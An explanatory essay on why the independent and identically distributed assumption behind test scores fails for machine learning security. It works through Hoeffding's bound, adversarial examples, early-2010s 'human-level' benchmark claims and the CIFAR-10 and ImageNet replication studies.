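# Why the independent and identically distributed assumption breaks down for machine learning security

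## The i.i.d. assumption and what a test score proves under it

Machine learning is a way of producing a program from examples. To make software that tells lemons from limes, an engineer collects photographs and labels each one "lemon" or "lime", rather than writing rules about colour and shape. She then runs an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until its answers match the labels. Programs made this way filter e-mail, read handwriting, recognise faces and flag malicious software.

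Before deploying such a program, its owner wants to know how often it will be wrong. The usual evidence is a test score, the share of wrong answers on examples not used in training. Statistical theory turns that score into a guarantee about future errors if past and future examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This condition is often roughly true when nobody has a reason to fool the model.

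### Training set, test set and error rate

A supermarket might put a camera above the scales at its self-checkout tills. When a shopper puts down loose fruit or vegetables, a model identifies the item from a photograph so that the till can charge the right price. To build the model, the supermarket collects photographs from its tills, and its staff label each one with the item it shows. The engineers then split the labelled photographs into a *training set*, from which the algorithm learns the model's parameters, and a *test set*, which they hold back until training is over.

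Both sets come from the same source, the *data distribution*, or D: everything that shoppers put on those scales, with each item, bag, angle and kind of lighting turning up as often as it does in the shops. Nobody can write D down, and the supermarket only ever sees draws from it. The *error rate*, r, is the probability that the model gives the wrong name to an item drawn from D. Since D is out of reach, r is too, and the test score serves as an estimate of it. (Many papers report accuracy, the share of right answers, which is one minus the error.)

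The photographs are *identically distributed* if every one of them comes from D. This condition fails if the engineers train on photographs from July and test on photographs from December, when satsumas have replaced strawberries. The photographs are *independent* if no draw influences another, so that knowing what one photograph shows doesn't help an engineer predict the next. This fails if the engineers count a hundred frames of the same melon as a hundred examples. Neither condition requires the classes to be balanced, so the photographs can be i.i.d. even if onions are fifty times as common as quinces.

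Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same setup as a protocol. A learner receives n examples drawn i.i.d. from an unknown but fixed distribution and returns a prediction rule. New examples then arrive from the same distribution without their labels, and the learner's goal is a low expected loss on them. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is r.

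### Two ways to break the assumption

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the text of a keynote lecture to a workshop on deep learning security, gives two reasons not to rely on this protocol for security, one for each half of the i.i.d. assumption. Attackers can send unusual inputs, so the examples a model receives in use do not come from the distribution that produced its training and test sets. They can also search for a single input that the model gets wrong and send it every time they interact with the system, so the inputs are not independent. At the supermarket, a shopper might wrap avocados in something odd to confuse the camera, or might discover that avocados in a certain paper bag ring up as onions and bring that bag every week.

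In Goodfellow's view, the field took so long to worry about this because models made so many mistakes on ordinary i.i.d. data that mistakes under attack didn't stand out. That changed around 2013, when models began to match human scores on several benchmarks.

His own example of an unusual input was a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model gave it one tag, "material". His family could tell it was fruit, and their top guess was an apple, though they were not certain. When he blurred the photo, the model recognised it as "still life photography", so it could handle this general kind of picture, and the bag had caused the failure.

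The apple counts as an *adversarial example*, a term that Goodfellow coined and now applies to any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. The earliest work used the term for slightly altered copies of normal inputs, but his definition doesn't require that. The standard of correctness is the right answer, and human judgement is only the best available approximation to it in tasks such as naming objects. An input counts even if it fails to fool the model, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

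Either violation can occur without a malicious person. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that a model can do badly because the camera in use differs from the one that took the training pictures, or because phone users take less tidy photographs than the people who curate datasets. In Seldin's example, past data may predict congestion on a network link well, but the predictions stop being true once engineers reroute traffic according to them. An attacker, unlike a new camera, can choose the shift, and looks for the one that the model handles worst.

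### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

How much of this an attacker can do depends on the system. Security engineers record the answer in a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), a taxonomy from the United States' standards agency, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Goodfellow asks researchers to go further and define a game that specifies each player's permitted actions and cost. The defender usually outputs a class, though some versions of the game also permit *abstention*, a refusal to classify the input. The attacker's actions are the inputs he can present.

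The two costs need not be opposites. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses a common formulation in which the defender's payoff is the model's accuracy under attack and the attacker's payoff is the accuracy lost to the attack. An *untargeted attack* succeeds with any wrong output, but many real attackers need one specific wrong output, which makes theirs a *targeted attack*. The shopper with the avocados wants the till to register onions and gains nothing if it registers truffles. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder facing a face recognition system at the door of a secure building has to pass for a person who has access. A targeted attacker can therefore use only some of the errors that make up r.

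The attacker's knowledge is the other main variable. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's parameters and can run an exact copy on his own machine. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. This definition of "black box" is the most useful for studying deployed systems, but usage varies, and Goodfellow complains that papers using the term differ widely in how much access they assume. Some allow the attacker no contact with the model, and others let him send unlimited inputs. It also matters whether he knows the task and the type of model, and whether he sees only the chosen class or also the probabilities behind it. A presentation by Vassilev, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, adds a "gray box" category for attackers with partial knowledge.

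The order of moves matters a great deal. If the attacker moves first, the defender can collect the attacks, train on them and usually win. Text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites ask visitors to type, are an example. The website is the attacker here because it is trying to fool a neural network, and it has to publish its distortions before anyone tries to read them. According to Goodfellow, machines have been able to read them since 2013. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model and adapt. Goodfellow calls this version extremely difficult and says it is the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

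In practice the defender nearly always moves first, because of how people deploy models. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes how engineers freeze the parameters after training and then use the same parameters to produce every answer indefinitely. This is sensible because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a working model, whereas engineers can test a frozen model thoroughly before release. But an attacker can also study a frozen model at leisure, and what he learns will continue to apply.

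### The guarantee behind a test score

Suppose for now that nobody is attacking. The supermarket has a finished model. It draws n fresh photographs from D and finds that the model misnames some share of them, the test score s. For each photograph i, let Xᵢ be 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Under the i.i.d. assumption the Xᵢ behave like tosses of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability r, and s is the average of n tosses. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far such an average can stray from the coin's true bias. With probability at least 1 − δ,

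|s − r| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The number δ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading test set. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/0.05) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 gives about 0.000184, and the square root is about 0.0136. A test on 10,000 photographs therefore places r within about 1.4 percentage points of the score, at 95% confidence. If the model misnamed 2% of the test photographs, the supermarket can conclude that r is below 3.4%. Strictly, the 95% applies to the random draw of the test set, because r is a fixed number. Seldin notes that the probability in such statements is over the sample average.

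This result is strong because the formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the model or on how complicated D is. It applies to a neural network with billions of parameters as well as to a three-line rule. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% widens the margin only from 1.4 to 1.9 points. Narrowing the margin takes far more data, because the margin shrinks with the square root of n. At δ = 5%, a margin of one point needs about 18,400 photographs, and a margin of a tenth of a point needs about 1.8 million.

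Hoeffding's formula also gives a wider margin than necessary for good models, because it has to cover coins of every bias, including fair ones, which vary the most. When r is 2% and n is 10,000, the standard deviation of the score is only 0.14 percentage points. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) uses a refined version of the inequality that takes the variance into account. If the model makes no errors on the test set, the margin in that version shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The paper notes that an exact binomial calculation would be slightly tighter still. With zero errors on 10,000 photographs, the exact calculation puts r below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. This is the best result a test of that size can give, and it still allows for up to about one failing input in every 3,300.

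The guarantee also requires engineers to fix the model before they look at the test set. The derivation in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) first fixes a classifier, because only then are its errors on the held-out examples i.i.d. too. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives the same warning about its version of the rule, which is not automatically a guarantee if the same sample is used to fit and score the classifier. The extreme case is a model that answers by looking up the most similar training example. When scored on its own training set, it finds each example itself and makes no errors, whatever r is.

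A milder form of the problem arises when engineers compare several models on one test set and keep the winner. Each model's score is an unbiased estimate on its own, but the winner's score is biased, since it may have won partly because this test set happened to suit it. Seldin points out that only the way people use a test set protects it, not its name. A wider error margin can account for some reuse. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, the margin that holds for all of them at once on 10,000 photographs is about 2.3 points, instead of 1.4 for a single model.

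### Where each assumption enters

Identical distribution is enough to make the test score an unbiased estimate of r, even without independence. If every test photograph comes from D, then each Xᵢ has expected value r, and so does their average. Identical distribution also makes r worth estimating, with or without independence, because r equals the error rate at the tills only if the items there come from D too.

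Independence makes the score concentrate near r. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality shows exactly where. To bound the probability that the score exceeds r by ε or more, it introduces a positive number λ, exponentiates, and applies Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds t with probability at most its mean divided by t). This gives

P(s − r ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[ e^(λ(X₁ − r)) · e^(λ(X₂ − r)) · … · e^(λ(Xₙ − r)) ].

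If the Xᵢ are independent, the expectation of this product equals the product of the n expectations. Each of those is at most e^(λ²/8), so the right-hand side is at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). Setting λ = 4ε minimizes this bound, giving e^(−2nε²). Doubling this to cover scores that are too low as well as too high, and setting the result equal to δ, gives the formula for the margin. Seldin identifies the first of these steps, replacing the expectation of the product with the product of the expectations, as the one that fails without independence. He adds that the result itself can fail too, because the average of some dependent variables never approaches its expected value, however many variables there are.

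The first case is a change in the distribution alone. Suppose that 2% of the items on the scales are in mesh bags, and that the model misnames all of these and nothing else. Then r is 2%, and a test on 10,000 photographs will give a figure very close to it. Now a group of shoppers reads about the flaw and puts everything in mesh bags. They still choose their fruit independently of one another, and all of their purchases were possible under D, but the model misnames every item. The 2% score is still correct for D, and a test set a hundred times as large would only have made it accurate to one more decimal place.

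If the inputs in use come from a distribution that makes no input more than c times as likely as D does, the error rate in use is at most c times r. If mesh bags rose from 2% to 6% of purchases at Christmas, for example, the errors would triple. For shoppers who use only mesh bags, c is 50, so the bound is 50 times 2%, or 100%. So r is informative when something keeps c small. Ordinary shoppers' habits may do that, but they don't limit an attacker, who can also present things that no shopper has ever placed on the scales, for which no value of c is large enough.

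Photographs can all come from D without being independent. Suppose the engineers still have 10,000 photographs from the right shops in the right season, but these are 100 identical frames of each of 100 items. Each photograph, taken singly, is still a draw from D, so the score is still unbiased. But the model names either all the copies of an item correctly or none of them, so the average behaves like an average of 100 tosses. With n = 100, the formula gives a wider margin of about 13.6 points, and a score of 2% would be compatible with an r above 15%. If all 10,000 frames showed a single onion, the score would be either 0% or 100%, and more frames of that onion would not bring it closer to r.

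### Changed distributions, dependent inputs and single failures

Machine learning security can depart from the textbook setting in three ways: the distribution changes, the inputs depend on one another, or the concern is any single failure instead of the average. Discussions often treat these as one problem, but they can occur separately, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Most research on adversarial examples has studied changed distributions. In the standard procedure, as Goodfellow describes it, the researcher draws each example from the data distribution and searches separately for the small permitted alteration that most raises the model's loss on it. The altered examples follow a new distribution close to the old one, but they are still independent of one another. The score averages the worst-case results over all the starting examples. Goodfellow objects that a real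 attacker can often choose the starting example too, so the standard score does not measure the true worst case.

Inputs can depend on each other in two ways, which affect the share of errors differently. A till camera that sends a hundred frames of each item produces clumps of errors, but in the long run the share of errors is still r, because no one selected the items for being misread. An attacker who sends ordinary items until one fails, and then sends only that one, makes his later inputs depend on the model's earlier answers, and the share of errors climbs towards 100%. In probability theory this is also a change of distribution, since the later inputs come only from the part of D where the model fails. The distinction is still useful in practice because every item this attacker sends is a natural one that might have come from any shopper, so a defence that examines inputs one at a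 time for signs of tampering will find nothing. Goodfellow argues for the same reason that methods built to withstand a shifted distribution will not stop an attacker who repeats himself.

This limit still applies to recent theorems. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, acknowledges that the attacks in its experiments fall outside its i.i.d. theorem because they adjust each candidate adaptively. A companion theorem allows for a bounded change in distribution, but the paper says that an attacker who directly targeted the detector's threshold could plausibly cause a larger change than any attack it tested.

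Even if every input is i.i.d. and everyone is honest, a single failure can matter, depending on what is at stake. If r is 2%, the probability of at least one error in 200 independent inputs is about 98%. For a supermarket, that means a few mispriced onions. For a company screening files for malware, one miss may be enough to let an intruder in, in which case an average is the wrong quantity to report. The field still mostly reports averages. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the robustness literature, lists the belief that average robustness approximates worst-case safety among eight assumptions that the papers it reviewed relied on without validating.

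Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot write that testing provides a lower bound on failures, while security needs an upper bound. An engineer who has found n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, but would like to know that at most n do. Hoeffding's inequality does supply an upper bound, but only on the probability that a draw from D lands on a failing input. It does not limit how many failing inputs there are, or how hard they are to find for someone looking for them.

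Which of these concerns matters most depends on the threat model, and Goodfellow works through two cases that lead to different conclusions. In one, a building has face recognition at the door, and an intruder wears glasses with a pattern on the frames designed to fool the system. If he has to test his glasses in front of a guard, he cannot make many attempts, because a failed one may end in arrest. A low average error rate on faces with such glasses is then a real deterrent. If he can buy the same system and experiment at home, the deterrent largely disappears. The average is still somewhat useful, because it indicates what share of people could get in with the right glasses, and a hostile organisation would have to recruit one of them.

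The other case is a detector of fake images that is right 99% of the time on a random mixture of real and fake ones. A propagandist can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts, at no risk to himself, and see which ones the detector flags. Many different pictures would damage the same cause, so it hardly matters to him which one gets through. He needs only one success, which he can then spread as widely as he likes, and the detector's approval makes the picture more credible than it would have been if no detector existed.

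## The human-level benchmark results of the early 2010s

Between 2011 and 2015, several research groups reported that neural networks had matched or exceeded human accuracy at recognising traffic signs, digits, faces and everyday objects. Most of the models were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Later models have since surpassed these scores.

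Each report compared a model's test score with a human score, but the teams obtained the human scores in very different ways. One team tested 32 volunteers, another relied mainly on one trained annotator, and a third gave a round figure without saying who had measured it.

### Traffic signs and handwritten digits

The most careful comparison comes from a 2011 competition on German traffic signs. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built its dataset from about ten hours of daytime video taken from a car (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). They cut the signs out of the frames, so contestants only had to name each sign, not find it in the scene. They dropped any sign with fewer than 30 images and any type with fewer than nine signs, which reduced 70 types to 43. They kept 30 images of each remaining sign, evenly spaced along the car's approach, and put all 30 in the same set to keep the training and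 test sets independent.

The winning entry, from the Swiss research institute IDSIA, correctly classified 99.46% of the 12,630 test images. It averaged the outputs of 25 neural networks, five for each of five contrast settings (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*).

To measure human performance, Stallkamp and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 32 people labelled about 400 random images each and averaged 98.84%. In the other, eight people took a trial on 500 images, and the best of them then labelled the whole test set over several sessions, scoring 99.22%. That works out at just under 100 errors for the best person and nearly 150 for the group, compared with 68 for the committee. Cireşan and colleagues' statement that humans made twice as many errors therefore describes the average volunteer, while the best person made about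 one and a half times as many as the committee.

People and networks failed on different signs. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed limits, especially at low resolution, where the digits blur together. This person made no errors on images larger than 45 pixels or on the blue mandatory signs. The committee of networks was better at speed limits but misnamed some signs with reflections or graffiti on them, which people find easy. More than 15% of its errors were on one diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, because light had washed out the yellow centre in about half the images of that sign.

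That diamond also shows a weakness in the statistics. The 12,630 images come from only 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each, and the errors cluster by sign. Stallkamp and colleagues report that the committee's lead over the best person was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treats every image as independent. The effective sample size is somewhere between 421 and 12,630, so the evidence for a real lead is weaker than the p-value suggests. Stallkamp and colleagues also caution that the task was unfamiliar to the volunteers and unlike real driving, and that the best person still beat every other algorithm in the final by a wide margin.

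*The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) describes more basic problems with an earlier online round. The labelling tool moved to the next image after each click, so an accidental double-click counted as a human error. Some contestants submitted many entries that seemed to differ only in their settings. Tuning a model to the test set biases its score, so the organisers limited the number of entries. The best entry scored 98.98%. The printed human score of 99.81% must be a misprint, because it is too high to match the scores on the separate groups of signs and is ranked below an entry with 98.97%. A score of 98.81% would fit. For the final, the organisers used images that no contestant had seen. The leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute that ran the competition, lists a later network at 99.71%.

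Cireşan and colleagues also compared their method with people on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A committee of 35 networks misclassified 23 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.23%. The researchers called this result near-human, based on a human error rate of about 0.2% from earlier work. The difference is about three digits, and many of the 23 had broken strokes or wrong labels, so MNIST left little room to measure further improvement.

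### House numbers and distorted text

In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers in Google's street photographs so that Google could place buildings on its maps. (Goodfellow later gave the lecture on machine learning security.) They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, since one wrong digit would send a visitor to the wrong building. On a public test set, the network correctly read 96.03% of complete house numbers and 97.84% of individual digits.

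The engineers put human accuracy at 98%, without saying how it had been measured. The network's 96% fell short of that, and they considered it too low for a map. To reach 98%, they used abstention, discarding every answer to which the network assigned a probability below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 98% of the remaining answers were right, which left answers for 95.64% of the images.

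Without the threshold, the network gets 96.0% of the images right and 4.0% wrong. With it, about 93.7% are right, 1.9% are wrong and 4.4% get no answer, so the threshold removes about half the wrong answers but also some correct ones. On a harder internal collection, with photographs from more than 12 countries, the network read 91% of numbers correctly overall and reached 98% accuracy by answering only 89% of the time.

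This trade-off makes sense for a map, because Google often has several photographs of the same building and can pay people to read the difficult ones. It is weaker support for a claim that the network matches humans. If the 98% for human operators covers every image they saw, the comparison is between people reading all the images and a network reading only the easier ones. The network's 98% also holds only while the photographs come from the same source.

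The team then trained a similar network on the hardest category of puzzle from reCAPTCHA, Google's service for telling people from bots. The network transcribed 99.8% of 100,000 test images correctly. A computer program distorts the words in these puzzles, so D is close to the fixed source that the theory assumes, and the engineers had millions of draws from it for training. They did not report human accuracy on the same puzzles. They warned that the result did not make reCAPTCHA as a whole less effective against abuse, because the service already relied on other cues about its users. But they conceded that distorted text by itself had lost much of its value as a test.

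### Faces

In face verification, a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on four million pictures of more than 4,000 people. It was right 97.35% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, and cut the previous best error by more than 27%. They claimed that the network came close to human performance, a more modest claim than the one for traffic signs.

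A single accuracy figure combines false matches, where the model takes two people for one, with missed matches, where it fails to recognise the same person twice. The difference matters greatly for security because an intruder at a secure door needs a false match with somebody who has access, and the 97.35% does not measure how often that would happen.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge was an annual contest in labelling photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Each photograph had one official label out of 1,000. Since many pictures contain several objects, the organisers ranked entries by *top-5 error*, the share of images for which the official label was not among the model's five guesses. GoogLeNet won in 2014 with a top-5 error of 6.7% on the full test set of 100,000 images.

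In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the challenge's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, examined how well a person would do at the task. They built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class, and the annotator clicked on five classes. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they overlooked classes they did not know were on the list, so the organisers relied on two people who had practised.

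One annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the ImageNet test set, which takes 25 hours at the average pace of about one image a minute. The annotator's error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a one-sided p-value of 0.022, using a test that treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples. GoogLeNet alone was wrong on 72 images and the annotator alone on 46, and a test that accounts for this pairing gives a p-value of about 0.008. This annotator really was better than GoogLeNet at this task.

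The other annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on those images. Nearly half of the annotator's mistakes came from failing to spot the right class in the list. The best model of 2014 was therefore slightly worse than one annotator and much better than the other. People came to quote the first annotator's 5.1% as the human error rate.

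*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet and claimed to be the first to surpass human performance. That result came from combining six models, the best of which had an error rate of 5.71% on a separate validation set. The 4.94% is reliable because the contest's server calculated it from the full test set. The human error rate of 5.1% is much less certain because it comes from one annotator and 1,500 images. Its 95% margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, while the claimed lead is only 0.16. The same annotator could easily have beaten the model on a different 1,500 images, and a different annotator could have lost to it by a wide margin.

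Russakovsky and colleagues also went through the errors on the 1,500 images by hand. The annotator made 76 and GoogLeNet made 102, and only 30 images defeated both. The main causes they found were these:

| Cause | Annotator's errors | GoogLeNet's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the class was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 | – |
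| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

Another five or so of the 1,500 images simply had the wrong official label, which costs people and models about equally.

### What "human-level" meant

Fifty of the annotator's 76 errors came from not knowing the classes well enough. Without them, the human error rate would have been 1.7%. Goodfellow made this point in his 2018 lecture, using the example of the dhole, a wild dog that has its own ImageNet class. Someone who has never heard of a dhole can see the animal clearly and still mislabel it. A model doesn't have this problem because the list of classes is built into it. Its training set also averages about 1,200 pictures per class, while the annotator had 13 small examples of each and a search box.

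Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that on everyday categories machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people. They attributed their model's success partly to its ability to make fine distinctions, such as those among the 120 breeds of dog in the dataset. Its error rate also varied widely between classes. The model made no errors on 113 of the 1,000 classes, but it missed 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants.

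"Human-level" therefore meant that a model's average error on one curated collection of images was close to that of particular people working under the same rules. How the images were chosen matters as much as who the people were. The traffic-sign result covers common German signs, photographed by day and already cropped from the scene. ImageNet's organisers had dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach" because nobody could say exactly where in a picture the object was. Researchers who later collected new test sets found it hard to match the original images, even when drawing from the same source.

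A person and a model with the same average accuracy can also fail in different ways, and for security this difference matters more than the averages. The 72 photographs that the annotator labelled correctly and GoogLeNet did not are the kind an attacker would want, because a person looking at them would notice nothing wrong. Some of the causes are also easy to produce on purpose. An attacker can put a filter on a photograph or make an object smaller in the frame, but can't make a person forget what a common object looks like. The table does not measure how often such changes would cause errors, because Russakovsky and colleagues counted filters only among the errors and not among the pictures that GoogLeNet got right.

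### Why the scores changed the security question

The error rates support Goodfellow's view that mistakes under attack were unremarkable when models often made mistakes on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best published error was 18.5% until Cireşan and colleagues lowered it to 11.21%. A model with an 18.5% error rate has a 64% chance of misclassifying at least one of five independently chosen photographs. At the traffic-sign committee's error rate of 0.54%, that chance is under 3%. If an attacker can make a model that accurate fail almost every time, its ordinary error rate can't explain the failures.

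High scores also led companies to deploy the models. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that their system had already helped extract nearly 100 million house numbers from street photographs worldwide. The people who painted those numbers had no reason to try to deceive the system.

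## What new test sets for the same tasks showed

The human-level scores of the early 2010s came from test images that the same people had gathered in the same way as the training images. This made the two sets as close to identically distributed as researchers can manage, but the scores didn't show how a model would do on pictures of the same things gathered by somebody else. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, copying the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, even though nobody was trying to make the models fail. Researchers have since argued about how much of the ImageNet drop comes from the models and how much from the new images.

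### How a test set takes on its collectors' habits

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators chose their pictures. They first gathered a large pool of candidates for each class through image search. They then showed the candidates to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the pictures that a convincing majority picked as correct. Each step narrows the collection, because someone has to take a photograph, choose to upload it and attach words that a search will find, and then enough workers have to recognise the object in it. Goodfellow remarks that datasets made this way tend to show clean, canonical views, and the workers would probably have rejected his example of an apple in a mesh bag.

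If a collection of apple pictures is split at random, the test set and the training set share any patterns that come from how the pictures were taken and chosen, in about the same proportions. A model can learn these patterns and score higher on the test. The score is still a sound estimate of the error rate on D, the distribution the pictures came from, but D only covers pictures collected by the same people in the same way, not all pictures of apples.

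*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) showed how distinctive such habits are. A classifier trained to tell which of 12 well-known datasets a picture came from was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the experiment with a modern network and three very large web collections that their makers had meant to be diverse. The network named the right source for 84.7% of pictures it had not seen before, compared with 33% for guessing. Size and variety had not removed the traces of the collectors' habits, though this doesn't prove that a model trained on one of these collections will do badly elsewhere.

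A test set's labels can also favour models trained on similarly labelled data. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled images on which most researchers test, and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Correcting the labels raised the accuracy of models trained in the usual way by at most 1.2 points, but raised that of multimodal language models (chatbots that accept pictures) by 5 to 6 points. One likely reason is that ImageNet's training labels contain the same kinds of mistake as its test labels, so models trained on them had learned to reproduce some of the test set's errors. The multimodal models, with their broader training, had not, so some of their correct answers counted as wrong under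 the original labels.

An earlier relabelling, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), had produced similar results. The researchers kept the original label wherever all of their models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five human raters per task said whether each candidate label applied. Recent gains in accuracy were substantially smaller when measured with the new labels than with the original ones.

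### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a hand-picked subset of Tiny Images, a noisy collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures, each filed under the search keyword used to find it. Recht and colleagues could therefore return to the same source for a new test set. They traced every CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and listed the 25 most common keywords in each of the ten classes, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset. The keywords matter because the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and a new set full of airliners would have been a different test.

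One of the researchers then took the role of the original project's student labellers, looking through the existing pictures for each keyword, following the original instruction sheet, and picking about 9,000 similar candidates from the leftover pictures. A second researcher reviewed the picks and removed the unclear ones. From the rest, they sampled about 2,000 images with the same mix of keywords as the original, and removed near-copies of pictures already in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier on the new images until they had finished collecting them.

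For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr again for photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and hired workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of a class, and clicked on the pictures that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each picture. The share of them who clicked on it is its *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the picture as its class. The researchers had mixed original ImageNet pictures into the grids, so they could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in the old set and draw new pictures to match, ten per class and 10,000 in all.

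They tested models from a decade of research. The growth in error in the last column is calculated from their accuracies:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model of 2018 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
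| ImageNet: best model of 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 1.5 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 1.3 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors (no deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 1.2 |

The ranking of the models barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell to third, within a tenth of a point of the new leader. Recht and colleagues could use a straight line to predict a model's accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on the old one. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.69 more points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

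They read this as a sign that better models are also more robust, which is true if one counts percentage points lost. But the last column shows that the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate almost tripled on the new images, while the crudest model's less than doubled. By failure rate, which is what a security engineer cares about, the old score was most misleading for the most accurate model.

The multiplier also gives a lower limit on how far the distribution moved. If no input becomes more than c times as likely, the error rate can grow at most c-fold, so c must have been at least about 2.8 here, sampling error aside. The distribution moved this far even though the two researchers tried to change nothing.

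### Whether reuse of the test sets caused the drop

The obvious suspect was overuse. Researchers had tuned models against the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years, so the models might have come to fit those particular images. Recht and colleagues separate this from the other possible causes by splitting the difference between the two scores. Write s for the error on the old test set, r for the error rate on its source, and s′ and r′ for the same quantities on the new one. Then

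s − s′ = (s − r) + (r − r′) + (r′ − s′).

The first term is the effect of reusing the test set, the second is the effect of a changed distribution, and the last is sampling error. The new images played no part in building the models, so the usual guarantee applies to the sampling error. With 10,000 images, it is at most about one point at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99%, so it can't account for a drop of 11 points.

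Nobody can tell these two explanations apart from a single model, but a decade of models makes it possible. Later models went through more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If tuning had inflated the scores, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old, and the line should have flattened. Its slope was above 1 on both benchmarks. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was an unlikely explanation, but they could not exclude the possibility that it inflated every model's original score by roughly the same amount, which would lower the line without flattening it.

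Another experiment also provides evidence against overfitting to the official test set, at least on CIFAR-10. The researchers pooled the old training and test images, split them afresh in five ways and retrained three models on each split. A VGG network that scored 93.6% on the official test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the reshuffled test sets, but 84.9% on the new images. If its designers had fitted it to the official test images, it should have done worse on other images from the same collection. Re-splitting the old data would not have revealed the drop, which appeared only on newly collected images.

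They tested several other explanations for the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10, but none accounted for enough of it. Retuning a VGG network's settings for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised it by at most half a point. Following Torralba and Efros, they also trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely above chance. But a shift can be this hard to detect in the images and still double the error rate. Even someone who knew the correct labels, and guessed "new" whenever the VGG network was wrong and "old" whenever it was right, would be correct only about 54% of the time.

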